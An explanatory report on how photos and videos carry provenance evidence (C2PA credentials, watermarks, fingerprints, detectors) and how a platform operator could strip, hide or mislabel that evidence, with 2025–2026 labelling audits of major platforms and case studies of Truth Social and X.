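# Synthetic media provenance when the platform's operator is the adversary

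## How can a photo or video carry evidence of where it came from?

The provenance of a photo, video or recording is its history: what device or program made it, who edited it, and what happened to it on its way to the viewer. Provenance became a pressing concern when generative AI made it easy to produce realistic pictures of events that never took place. Companies have since built several methods for recording where a file came from or guessing it afterwards. The best known is the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body formed in 2021 out of Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, a BBC and Microsoft effort. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on what those systems produce, with a few months' grace for systems already on the market.

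Most of these methods need help from the social media platform that carries the file. The platform's operator is whoever controls its servers, apps, rules and labels, whether that is a company or an owner who can give the company orders. The operator decides how much of the evidence reaches users. Many platforms lose evidence through indifference. A platform is hostile if its operator spreads fakes or works against the evidence that would expose them.

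### From the maker to the viewer

Suppose a woman makes a ten-second clip of a flooded street with a commercial video generator. The company behind the generator controls this first step because its servers produce the pixels. As they do, they can add a hidden watermark, write notes into the file and attach a signed record of how the clip was made. The company can also keep a copy of that record in its own database, called a manifest store. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of these methods, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) consider signing on a company's servers much safer than signing on a personal computer, where the owner can usually replace or alter the signing program.

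Next she trims the clip in an editing program, so she and the program's vendor now control it. If the program supports the C2PA standard, it adds a new record to the clip's history, listing the earlier version as an "ingredient". If it does not, the old record may be lost, or it may stay in the file but no longer match the clip.

Once she uploads the file, it passes through software that the operator controls. The platform may then look for marks. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found that nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, say they find AI content by searching for signals attached by the tool that made it. The operator decides whether to look and what to do with the result.

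The platform's servers now produce several versions of the clip in different sizes and qualities. A person sees no difference, but the bytes have changed, and this processing often removes the signed record, which is called stripping. The operator then decides whether users see an AI label (a notice that the content is AI-made) and how easily they can find it. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in *Drowning in AI Slop* and found that Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

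Viewers can save only the file that the platform's servers send them, and only if the platform allows downloads. Rijsbosch and colleagues could download posts through the ordinary interface on TikTok, but on Instagram only short videos and on X only images. For other posts, viewers have to record the screen, which creates a new file with a new history. LinkedIn displays a small "cr" pin on pictures that arrive with a valid signed record, but according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, the displayed picture no longer contains the record, so readers can't use it to check the pin.

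### Five kinds of evidence

Plain metadata consists of text fields stored in the file beside the picture. Cameras write Exif fields, such as the time and place of capture. News organisations use IPTC fields for captions, sources and copyright. Many AI tools add a note that the output is synthetic. Anyone can read these fields with free software, and anyone can rewrite them, because no signature protects them. They show only what the last person or program to edit them chose to put there. That is usually good enough for an undisputed holiday photo, but it settles little in a dispute. Young and colleagues, for example, describe an attacker who changes the date on a genuine picture so that a current event passes for an old one.

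A Content Credential is a signed record of a file's origin and edits in the C2PA format. The record, called a manifest, contains assertions (statements about the file), a claim that gathers them together, and a digital signature over the claim. C2PA (2025) lists two assertions that every manifest must contain. The first lists the actions the signer says it performed and, under C2PA's guidance for implementers, must state whether the tool created the file from nothing or opened an existing one. The second is the hard binding, a cryptographic hash that ties the manifest to the exact bytes of the file and fails if protected bytes change. Anyone can read a manifest with a validator, which is free software that checks the signature and the binding and looks up the signer's certificate authority on a trust list. A valid manifest shows which tool signed the file, what the signer stated about it,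 and that the protected bytes haven't changed. The signer is normally a tool. Version 2.0 of the standard, released in January 2024, removed human identity from the core specification, so a newspaper that wants its own name on a picture adds a second signed statement.

A watermark is a slight alteration of the pixels or the sound that people do not notice and a matching decoder can pick up. Because the signal sits in the picture itself, it can outlast processing that throws metadata away. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, contrast it with a digital signature: a signature should break when someone alters the document, while an AI watermark should remain detectable. The answer comes as a probability. Who can read the mark depends on who has the decoder. Some companies keep it for their own staff, some share it with chosen partners such as journalists, and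 some let the public use it. Google's SynthID is a mixed case, since anyone can ask Google's Gemini model to check a file but Google runs the check. A positive result answers one question, whether a tool that uses this particular mark produced or altered the file. A negative result proves little, since the tool may have used a different mark or none. (A logo laid over the picture is a visible watermark. Anyone can see it, crop it out or paste it onto something else.)

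A fingerprint is a compact description of a picture, computed without changing the file and designed so that a resized or lightly edited copy yields nearly the same description. Software compares the fingerprint with a database, so whoever holds the database can tell whether the picture, or one very like it, has turned up before. Platforms already use this method to find known abuse images and copyrighted material. Two different pictures can share a fingerprint, so C2PA recommends that a person review any match. Watermarks and fingerprints can both serve as a soft binding, a link from a changed copy of a file back to its manifest in a manifest store.

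An AI detector is a classifier, a program trained on many examples to tell synthetic content from camera footage. It estimates from the content alone whether AI made a file, so it needs no mark or database entry, and anyone with access to the program can run it. It tests only whether the file resembles the output of generators like those in its training examples, which doesn't establish what made it. The Content Credentials system, which people often mistake for a detector, recognises only information that someone deliberately put there, as Kaye and Dixon (2025) stress in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*.

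Commercial generators vary in what they attach to their output. Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools in September 2026 and inspected the files before uploading them anywhere. Six tools attached a manifest that a public validator could verify, and three of them (Gemini, OpenAI's tools and Runway) also added SynthID. Meta AI, Kling and HappyHorse wrote only plain metadata, though Kling and HappyHorse also added a visible watermark. Luma left a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal that the researchers could find. Someone who runs an open-source model at home may attach nothing, a gap that *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) lists among the main weaknesses of provenance schemes.

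### Which tool, what changes, and is it true?

A person who asks whether a video is real may be asking which tool made the file, whether anyone has changed it since, or whether what it shows is true. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) use "provenance" for the history of the file and "authenticity" for whether the content truthfully represents events. In their view, Content Credentials offer signals about provenance but do not prove authenticity.

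The three answers can easily conflict. C2PA's own security document describes someone photographing a high-definition television screen. The camera correctly signs what came through the lens and nobody alters the file afterward, but a viewer who takes the picture for a real event is still wrong. Young and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which an attacker uses an AI editing tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool accurately records that AI modified the picture, and a crude checker then presents the whole photograph as AI-made. Ordinary platform processing produces another mismatch when a compressed copy of a truthful video fails its hard binding, even though the scene is still real.

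A valid signature doesn't prove that a file's recorded history is true. According to C2PA, validation establishes that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that the signer is on a known trust list. The signer could still have put something false in the record, so Susser and colleagues go too far when they write that a signature can give assurance that the signed information is accurate. Trusting the record therefore depends on trusting the signer. Finding out whether the street really flooded takes other evidence, such as witnesses, other footage or weather records.

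### Who does the checking

Generator-side verification relies on marks that an AI tool, a camera or a publisher attached at creation. The platform's operator can't stop anyone from making these marks, because that happens before upload, but it is often the one that reads them. When a platform finds a manifest at upload and labels the post, its users see only the operator's report of the evidence.

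In recipient-side verification, the viewer checks the received file on a device or service that the platform does not control, for instance by opening a downloaded picture in an independent validator. The viewer no longer has to trust the operator's report of the result, but is still checking the copy that the operator delivered. The viewer also still has to trust a company. Someone who asks Gemini about a SynthID mark, for example, relies on Google for the answer.

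Fact-checkers, newsrooms, forensic experts, auditors and regulators do third-party verification. They can compare a file with the photographer's original or with other recordings of the same event. They can also use evidence that might mislead a casual viewer. Young and colleagues suggest giving forensic investigators access to weak signals, such as a near match between fingerprints, that companies should not show the general public.

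### Two test cases

Suppose a platform's owner wants to ruin a politician. The owner makes a realistic video of the politician accepting a bribe, using a commercial tool that signs and watermarks its output, as Gemini, OpenAI's tools and Runway do, and posts it on the platform. When the tool delivers the file, the evidence of its origin is about as strong as it can be, but the owner controls everything that happens to the file afterward. Much depends on the tool belonging to another company, because an operator who uses an in-house tool, such as X's Grok or TikTok's CapCut, also controls the marks at creation.

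In the second case a witness films soldiers firing on a crowd and posts the genuine clip. The operator calls it AI-made so that people will disbelieve it. The witness probably has no signed record of the clip's origin. In July 2026 IPTC's list of public implementations included Google's Pixel phones and some cameras from Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony, while Samsung's entry covered only pictures edited with AI on one phone range. Even a witness with a suitable phone may have good reason to stay anonymous. IPTC cites the consultant Paul Reinitz, who says complete anonymity and verified authenticity cannot be combined. It recommends his workaround, in which a news organisation confirms the source privately and signs the material under its own name.

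The owner's fake is easier to prove in theory, because a single surviving mark from the tool would show that AI produced the video. The witness's clip is genuine and so has no AI mark, but that doesn't prove it genuine, because many fakes have none either. Young and colleagues, citing reporting from Iran, list the use of AI-detection results to dismiss authentic content among the rising trends.

### The platform the designers had in mind

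Neither of these operators appears in the threat model that C2PA published with its standard. Its attacker can reach a large audience "as a social media user". In the stripping scenario, the attacker downloads a signed picture from a social media site, removes the manifest and reposts the picture. According to the threat model, the standard offers no protection against complete removal of a manifest, and the remedy is for the viewer's software to fetch a copy from a manifest store. For someone scrolling through a feed, that software is the platform's own app. The threat model also excludes attacks that reach the validator by breaking into the program around it, but an operator who writes that program can interfere with the validator without breaking in.

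C2PA treats platforms' loss of evidence as accidental, attributing missing manifests to "legacy or non-Content Credential capable platforms" that resize pictures without recording the change. Accordingly, Young and colleagues ask platforms to preserve manifests and let users download them, while IPTC tries to persuade platforms with the prospect of automatic labelling and less moderation work.

There are understandable reasons for this. Microsoft's early prototype was meant to get news from a trusted source to the public without tampering, so the adversary was a forger between the two. The standard is voluntary and worth little unless platforms adopt it, and Google and Meta sit on the C2PA steering committee, so the coalition was probably reluctant to design against its own members. Much stripping is also innocent. IPTC calls the metadata "removable by design", because many tools remove it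 legitimately and forced persistence might harm compatibility and users' control over their files. But deliberate stripping looks the same as the ordinary kind, so a hostile operator can pass one off as the other. Watermark researchers are less trusting. Susser and colleagues expect that users and distributors of AI content may try to remove the marks, and regard some resistance to removal as a basic requirement.

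The assumption of good faith matters most when a file has no evidence attached. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cautiously treats a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent". IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be a sign that content may not deserve trust, and Kaye and Dixon warn that absence can already count against a file. Susser and colleagues object that treating absence as a warning sign assumes a fairly stable, centralised environment in which the parties are not adversaries. A hostile platform's operator could strip the manifest from a clip that the witness's phone had signed, then cite its absence against the witness.

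## What can a platform's operator do to hide or fake that evidence?

An operator can strip a witness's record from a file and then point out that the record is missing. Doing so requires control over both the file and the text users read beside it. Software on ordinary platforms alters files and sets the text beside them millions of times a day, without anyone thinking about witnesses. A hostile operator has the same software and a motive to change its settings.

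### What the operator controls

A signed record stays usable after compression only if the platform's software copies it into each new file and signs a fresh record of the change. The operator can leave out that step. A watermark takes more work to remove, but the operator chooses how much to compress, resize or blur each picture, and can treat one account's uploads differently from another's. The operator could also send an untouched copy to a known researcher and a stripped copy to everyone else. Outsiders would catch that only by comparing downloads from several accounts.

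The operator also decides which posts get an AI label. In Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026), a tester uploaded pictures to X from tools that support C2PA and from tools that don't. X labelled some and not others, whether or not C2PA data was present, and the uploader couldn't remove a label that X had added automatically. Since May 2026, YouTube has labelled a video itself when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use and the creator hasn't said whether they used AI (YouTube, 2026). These labels look like test results, but users can't inspect the signals behind them on either platform, so an operator could leave an ally's fake unlabelled, or label an opponent's real footage, without announcing a policy change.

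An operator can exempt accounts from its rules on deceptive media by not enforcing them. It can keep a written list of exempt accounts, but an exemption works just as well if moderators learn to leave certain people alone, and then there is no document to find. Ranking is even harder to see from outside. The operator controls which posts appear in a feed and in what order, so it can show a fake to millions of people and the correction to a few thousand without deleting either. Delaying a correction has much the same effect, since one that arrives on the third day misses most of the people who saw the post on the first.

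The operator also writes the app, so it can omit the button that would show a file's history, or display a reassuring badge on a file with no recorded history. It can refuse downloads, as X and Instagram already do for many posts, and it can close or overprice the data feed that researchers use to sample posts. Without a sample, outsiders can point out individual missing labels but can't show that labels go missing more often on posts by the operator's friends.

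Some operators also run their own generator. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, makes and edits pictures inside X, which Musk also owns. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), the researcher Genevieve Oh found that over 24 hours in January the @Grok account posted about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone. Many began as ordinary photos people had posted of themselves, and the scandal led Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to open an inquiry into X. X later appeared to add a setting that limits how Grok can edit a user's uploads, though Shrivastava, in *X lets some users limit modification to their images with Grok AI*, relays reports that it blocks only some kinds of editing. Social Media Today notes that X watermarks Grok's pictures and videos, but Musk could order an unmarked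 version for everyone or for a single account.

An operator that controls the feed, the generator and the chatbot could also make the chatbot tell users that a fake video is real. In the first days of the Iran war in March 2026, many users asked Grok to check a video of rockets hitting Tel Aviv. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Finally Tries to Stop the Epidemic* reports that Grok seemed to tell them consistently that the video was real, even though Shayan Sardarizadeh, who tracks disinformation for the BBC, had pointed out signs of AI such as bizarrely shaped cars. Gizmodo blames Grok's general unreliability, which is the most likely explanation in this case.

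### What the operator cannot do

A digital signature is made with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. A validator checks the signature against the matching public key and rejects one made with any other key. An operator without Nikon's key therefore can't sign a false record in Nikon's name. It can delete Nikon's record and sign a new one with its own key, and the new record could falsely state, for instance, that AI produced the witness's clip. But the certificate would identify the operator as the signer, so anyone with a validator could see who made the statement.

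The operator can get around this without stealing a key. It could use the trivial-edit trick that Young and colleagues describe to get another company's AI tool to truthfully sign the witness's clip as AI-edited. It could do this to any file on its servers before users see it. The protection also fails when the operator owns the generator, because it then holds the generator's keys.

The operator also can't change copies that it doesn't hold. The witness may still have the original on a phone, and strangers copy the posts of famous people. The website Trump's Truth, for example, archives everything that Donald Trump posts on Truth Social, the platform of Trump Media & Technology Group. The archive's page for a repost by Trump (2026) on 23 November uses the archive's own copy of the attached picture, but it loads the profile photo from Truth Social's servers, so the company could change that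 photo at any time.

Such an archive shows what the platform published, which helps against an operator who later deletes or swaps a post. It can't recover a manifest that the platform removed at upload, because the archive never received it. Few archives follow the accounts of unknown witnesses, so if one of these witnesses loses the phone after uploading a clip, the operator may have the only copy.

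Other platforms, newspapers and fact-checkers are also free to contradict the operator. But their corrections may not reach the people who saw the fake, because the operator arranges the feed where they saw it.

### Four grades of operator

Operators differ in how many of these powers they use and on whose behalf. Four grades cover the range that matters for provenance:

| Grade | What the operator does | Seen in practice? |
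|---|---|---|
| Careless | Its software loses or misreads evidence, though nobody there decided that it should | Yes, on many platforms |
| Indifferent | It knows about the problem and could show users the evidence, but makes little effort | Yes, including on X |
| Partisan | Its owner posts fakes, and the rules and labels for other users do not reach the owner | Yes on X; in part on Truth Social |
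| Forging | It removes watermarks, attaches false records or knowingly labels real footage as fake | Hypothetical for X and Truth Social |

Meta's "Made with AI" labels, introduced on Instagram in 2024, are a clear example of carelessness. Photographers found the label on real pictures that they had barely edited, or had only cropped in Photoshop, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026). Meta later changed the wording to "AI Info". LinkedIn is probably also being careless when it displays a credential pin on pictures that no longer contain the credential.

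A careless operator and an indifferent one can leave the same damaged file, so an outsider can't tell from the file which of them handled it. The operator's response to complaints is a better guide. The difference matters because a careless operator may fix the problem when someone explains it, while an indifferent one usually needs a law or a financial reason to act.

The grades describe conduct, and one company can fit several at once. X, for example, is mostly indifferent towards ordinary users and partisan about its owner's posts.

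### Truth Social

Truth Social's parent, Trump Media & Technology Group, is a listed company, although Trump is often described as the platform's owner. Its interim chief executive is Kevin McGurn, a former Hulu and Vevo executive. He had been a consultant to the company, as he explains in Trump Media's *Sara Fischer and Kevin McGurn Interview Transcript* (2026). He replaced Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman, whose departure Condon reported in April in *Devin Nunes is no longer CEO of Truth Social* (2026). The week Nunes left, the company added Boris Epshteyn, a Trump aide for more than a decade, and the Trump fundraiser Meredith O'Rourke to its board, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Adviser, Fundraiser Snag Board Seats at Truth Social Firm* (2026).

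Trump is the largest shareholder in Trump Media, through a trust that his eldest son controls, and CJR (2026) valued the stake at 1.1 billion dollars in May. Three Democratic senators wrote that a trust with Trump as its sole beneficiary owned a majority of the company. In a reply dated 23 July, the company's general counsel, Glabe (2026), called that inaccurate, without saying which part was wrong or what the true share was. Trump's share may soon shrink, because shareholders vote on 14 December on a merger with TAE Technologies, a fusion energy company, and Trump Media (2026) expects its current shareholders to own about half of the combined business.

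Trump doesn't run the platform day to day, and none of this reporting shows him giving orders about labels or moderation. He counts as part of the operator here because few managers would put a warning on his posts when that means correcting someone who is the president, the largest shareholder and the father of the man who controls the shares.

Trump's account has posted AI images for a long time. PolitiFact describes pictures from early 2025 of Trump roaring beside a lion and conducting an orchestra, and a video of Gaza with money falling from the sky. Viewers don't need a watermark decoder to tell that these are fake. The Associated Press, quoted by Media Matters, called such AI images "self-evident in their fictitiousness" and attributed them to the meme style of Trump's social media team, which has promised to continue. This is a fairly good defence of the lion picture or the one of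 Trump dressed as pope.

It works less well for a picture that could be real. On 6 September 2026 the account posted an image of the actor Robert De Niro, a longtime critic of Trump, in a "Trump Is My President" T-shirt. The caption was "Even this jerk is beginning to get it!" For a Lead Stories fact check, *FAKE Image Of Robert De Niro With 'Trump Is My President' Shirt*, Thompson (2026) ran the picture through two tools. Hive Moderation, an AI detector, rated it 99.5 per cent likely to be AI-generated. OpenAI's own checking tool found a SynthID watermark, which means someone made the picture with OpenAI's tools. Thompson also searched the news and found no report that De Niro had changed his mind. Some followers surely took the post as a joke, but nothing in the caption indicated that it was one.

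The meme defence is weaker for the video of kneeling troops. Late on 15 November the account posted this clip of American soldiers praying on a runway, during a war in which, by the Pentagon's count, 23 American troops had died. Willis (2026), in *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video*, written for the left-leaning site Raw Story, points out that Lead Stories had identified the clip as AI-generated in April, when it was on TikTok. Anyone at Truth Social who searched for it would have found that seven-month-old fact check. The effect on viewers was the same whether nobody looked or nobody cared.

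The same account also publishes genuine material, sometimes before anyone else. After the shooting at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner in April 2026, Trump posted real security footage of a man running through a checkpoint. Other people then ran the footage through AI and passed off the result as the raw original (Briceño, 2026, *This isn’t ‘unedited raw security footage’ of the White House correspondents’ dinner*). The copy on Truth Social was the closest to the original, so viewers couldn't reasonably dismiss everything from the account as fake. They had to judge each file separately, using whatever evidence the platform had left in it.

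Truth Social left quite a lot of evidence in place in at least two cases. The generator's SynthID watermark was readable in the De Niro picture and also in a 4 August image of Trump between Generals Patton and MacArthur, which Lead Stories (2026) tested. *Donald Trump DID Post A Fake Photo Of Himself* (Tereszcuk, 2026) reports that the detector Hive gave May's picture of Trump walking with an alien a score of 98.8 per cent, and that Trump's Truth, an independent archive, had captured the post. All this evidence, along with an old TikTok post, came from outside the company. Nobody at Truth Social seems to have tried to remove the watermarks.

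That places Truth Social in the partisan grade, with one reservation. Its largest shareholder posts fakes, but the grade also requires an exemption from rules that apply to others. Thompson mentions no AI label on the De Niro post, but it isn't clear that the platform would have labelled the same picture from an ordinary account.

### X

The exemption is easier to see on X, because X had a written rule. Since April 2023, its policy had required the company to label or delete media that is "significantly and deceptively altered, manipulated or fabricated" and likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk shares manipulated video of Kamala Harris* (2024). On 26 July 2024, Musk reposted a campaign video in which an AI clone of Harris's voice called President Biden senile and Harris herself the "ultimate diversity hire". The account that first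 posted it had labelled it a parody. According to eNCA's *Musk faces criticism over deepfake Kamala Harris video*, Musk's repost included only "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji.

PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Shared Misleading AI Video of Vice President Kamala Harris* (2024) reported that the post had more than 128.9 million views after three days. Users proposed several corrections on the first night through Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced fact-checking system, but none was showing on Musk's post by Sunday afternoon.

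The video's creator, who posts as Mr Reagan, told The Decoder that he had clearly marked the video as parody and believed Musk hadn't thought anyone could mistake it for a real campaign advertisement. That may well be true, since the script is absurd enough that many viewers would get the joke. But the creator had thought a label worth adding, and the repost left it out, so Musk's much larger audience saw the video without it.

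In January 2026 Musk reposted an AI video of Venezuelans on their knees, crying and thanking Trump for removing President Maduro. The video passed for news, so it can't be defended as parody. It had 5.7 million views when The Independent reported that Sardarizadeh had traced it to a TikTok account that regularly posts AI videos. This time a Community Note did appear, pointing out among other things that the licence plates were wrong for Venezuela. The Daily Beast reported that Musk did not acknowledge the problem. The note is evidence against the harshest view of X, because it publicly corrected a video Musk had shared on a platform he owns. He may also have been fooled himself. An owner who spreads fakes in good faith still counts as partisan if the rules are never enforced against him, but he has little reason to tamper with evidence.

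Later that month Musk announced a "manipulated media" label by reposting DogeDesigner, an anonymous account that often reveals X's new features. DogeDesigner promised that the label would make it harder for "legacy media groups" to spread misleading clips, which would be an odd aim for a neutral test. PetaPixel noticed that the label was missing from a manipulated photo of a protester's arrest in Minnesota that the White House had just shared. The omission might mean nothing, since the feature was only days old, but X had published no criteria for the label, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it was a mistake.

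X's next measure came on 3 March 2026, when Nikita Bier, its head of product, said that users who post AI videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they are AI-generated would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, or permanently for a repeat offence. X would find them through Community Notes, metadata or other signals from AI tools. They could keep posting the videos, as 404 Media (2026) pointed out. According to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026), this was X's first rule requiring people to disclose AI content, and it covered only accounts in the revenue programme.

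Indicator, a publication about digital deception, said that X had for once behaved like a normal platform. The rule probably discourages people who post fake missile strikes for money. Gizmodo objected that it does nothing about people with other motives, such as swaying public opinion. An owner who posts for influence is the obvious example. The rule also ignores old or mislabelled footage and video game clips, which had fooled millions that same week. This is typical of an indifferent operator, which acts on the part of the problem that embarrasses it or costs it money.

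Musk may have intervened against provenance more directly. techyes' *X is working on ‘Made with AI’ labels*, apparently copied from the technology site The Verge, reports that X abandoned the C2PA standard after Musk stepped in. It gives no date or reason, so the claim needs confirming.

### How close is anyone to forging?

No operator in these cases removed a watermark to protect a fake, attached a false record or knowingly called real footage AI-made. The forging grade is a hypothesis for these two platforms, though they already have the means. There is no published test of X's label, which a supporter of Musk presented as a weapon against news organisations, and X's users can't remove an automatic AI label from their own posts. Meta's experience with the photographers shows that an operator could pass off a deliberate false label as a mistake, because it could point to plenty of similar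 mistakes.

One reason nobody has needed to go further is that people who post fakes openly have faced few consequences. Removing a watermark is worth the trouble only if an operator expects viewers to look for it and care whether it's there. Trump's account posted the fake of the kneeling soldiers seven months after Lead Stories had exposed it. Operators would have more reason to remove watermarks if phones or browsers began checking for them automatically, or if a court case or an election depended on a single clip.

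The Truth Social cases also suggest how outsiders might notice the change. In August and September 2026, OpenAI's watermark was still readable in pictures from Trump's account. If it became unreadable there but survived in the same tool's pictures from ordinary accounts, someone would probably have changed how the platform treats Trump's account. The test isn't conclusive, because whoever makes the pictures could remove the watermark before posting or switch to a generator that doesn't add one.

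## How much provenance data survives upload to today's platforms?

To recognise tampering, an outsider needs to know how much evidence platforms lose when nobody is tampering. Researchers and journalists have measured this several times since October 2025 by making AI files and uploading them. They checked whether the platform showed its users an AI label and whether a downloaded copy still contained evidence that someone else could check. A platform can do fairly well on labels and still discard nearly all the evidence in the file.

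### Which uploads received a label

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran the most recent test on 21 September 2026, with the 17 files they had made using ten AI tools. Every file showed a photorealistic person walking down a street. Fifteen contained at least one machine-readable mark, and the two from Luma had none. They posted the files publicly from an empty account, with standard upload settings, and looked for automatic labels 24 hours later. They uploaded only the eight videos to YouTube, which doesn't accept images.

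The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 per cent:

| Platform | Uploads labelled | Original metadata in downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | Mostly gone (videos only) |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | Mostly gone, but TikTok adds a signal of its own to posts it has labelled |
| X | 7 of 17 | Mostly gone (images only) |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | Mostly gone, with C2PA signals in some files (downloaded from the uploader's account) |

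X's labelling was consistent by tool. It labelled all seven files from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway, and none of the ten files from the other six tools. Four of those ten, from Adobe and CapCut, had manifests that a public validator accepted, so X doesn't label every file that has a valid Content Credential. X doesn't disclose its methods. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it missed both OpenAI files and Runway's image, all of which had valid manifests.

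IPTC explained some similar gaps in March 2026. OpenAI and Google were using different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest could read only the simpler one, which OpenAI used. Meta AI put its "made by AI" statement in a plain metadata field instead, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not check. So a platform can support the standard in good faith and still miss a valid record.

Instagram labelled Luma's image and YouTube labelled Luma's video, though neither file had a machine-readable mark. YouTube has its own detection system, and Instagram probably either used a detector too or recognized the visible watermark.

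### What was left in the files

The researchers downloaded what they could from the posts and repeated the checks they had run on the originals. Most of the metadata was gone, including the manifests, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for were still readable.

Only four of the fifteen marked files had a SynthID watermark: Gemini's image and video, OpenAI's image and Runway's image. For the other eleven, metadata was the only machine-readable evidence the researchers had found, so a copy without its metadata had no known machine-readable evidence of its origin. Grok's image had a valid manifest when it left Grok, and X correctly labelled the post, but someone who saved the picture from X would probably get a file with nothing in it to show that Grok had made it.

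TikTok's downloads are better because, when TikTok labels a post, it writes its own signal into the file, both as metadata and as a Content Credential that a validator can read. In 2024, according to MediaPost's *TikTok To Label AI Content Using External Metadata*, the company promised that credentials would stay on downloaded content and let anyone learn how it was made. Current practice is narrower. A file can arrive with Adobe's record and leave with TikTok's, so the viewer has to trust TikTok's account of what it found.

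If TikTok fails to label an AI-generated file, a downloaded copy may carry no provenance data from any source. The OpenAI video in this test came from the company's developer tools and had a valid manifest but no SynthID watermark. TikTok didn't label it, so a downloaded copy probably contained no machine-readable evidence that AI had made the video.

These results come from small samples posted from one account on one day. A single extra label would raise Instagram's score by about six percentage points and YouTube's by more than twelve, and the researchers warn that posting everything from one account in a short period may have affected the results. The test also used only AI-made files, with no signed photographs from real cameras. That a genuine photograph would lose its record too is therefore an inference, though a safe one, since compression software processes an image the same way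 whatever its manifest contains.

### Fakes already in circulation

Files straight from a generator are the easy case, so Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts at the end of August 2026 to see how platforms treat the fakes that ordinary users come across. They searched for fifteen words connected with public risks, such as "war", "Trump" and "migrants", and five connected with AI, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers examined 500 of the posts by hand.

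The 400 posts from the risk-related searches included 43 deepfakes, meaning fabricated or manipulated content realistic enough for a viewer to take as authentic. Only 14 of the 43 had an AI label. The rate ranged from about 20 to 50 per cent across the platforms, but each had only a handful of posts, too few to rank the platforms reliably. Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

The gap between 61 per cent in the upload test and 33 per cent here probably reflects what happened to the files before upload. Some makers use tools that add no marks, some remove the marks, and many people repost clips saved from another platform that had already stripped the marks. The comparison is rough because the researchers counted only fakes with clear signs of fabrication, so the best fakes are likely missing from the 43.

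Five posts in the sample had an AI label even though the annotators had found no clear sign of AI in them. Nobody outside the platforms can tell whether these posts are excellent fakes that the platform caught or real footage that it mislabelled.

### A year of audits

Indicator carried out the first large audit in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55 per cent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators, and TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool.

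For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 files with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105. Whether a file was labelled depended partly on which device the reporter used to upload it, which is easier to explain as unfinished software than as a policy.

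Instagram did much better in the September test, labelling all five files from the same three companies. IPTC had concluded in March that Instagram was reading the plain metadata field and ignoring C2PA, so Instagram probably began reading C2PA manifests between March and September. YouTube had correctly labelled everything from OpenAI in March, according to IPTC, but it missed the only OpenAI video in the September test.

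Indicator's published figures concern labels, but The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test that also looked at the files. The newspaper made one clip with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with default settings. None of them kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything. Its notice, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI and appeared in a description that users had to open. One clip is too few to reliably estimate a rate for any platform, but chance is unlikely to explain all eight losses.

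Labelling has clearly improved since then. The original records are still disappearing, and TikTok's signed downloads are the main advance on that side.

The Post also reported that Twitter had belonged to the C2PA coalition until Musk bought the company. That supports part of the account that X abandoned the standard after Musk intervened, but it doesn't show who made the decision or why. X evidently still detects some marked files.

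### The Oversight Board's criticism of Meta

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, examined one failure in detail, in a decision that SiliconANGLE (2026) covered on 10 March. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted an AI video of ruined buildings in Haifa with the words "Live now". The person behind it was in the Philippines. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video got more than 700,000 views.

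The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* describes how an AI-generated video got past Meta's checks. Six users reported it, but Meta's automated systems did not send it to a human reviewer. A misinformation classifier put it in the queue for outside fact-checkers, but they never reviewed it. Agence France-Presse had already identified a nearly identical video from TikTok as AI-generated. Meta's policy staff looked at the post only after the Board took up the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful. The Board later found other versions on Meta's platforms, none of them labelled.

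Automatic labelling could not have helped, because Meta's system then worked only on still images and relied on metadata. A video got a label if the uploader disclosed the use of AI or if Meta's policy staff intervened. The Board pointed out that a page pretending to be a news source would never disclose this. By September 2026, Meta could label videos automatically, and Instagram did so for six of the eight test videos.

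The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the post without a "High Risk AI" label. It also recommended that Meta attach Content Credentials and invisible watermarks to everything its AI tools produce, and show credentials to users instead of confining them to "back-end systems". These recommendations aren't binding. In September, Meta AI's image still had neither a Content Credential nor a watermark that the researchers' tools could read.

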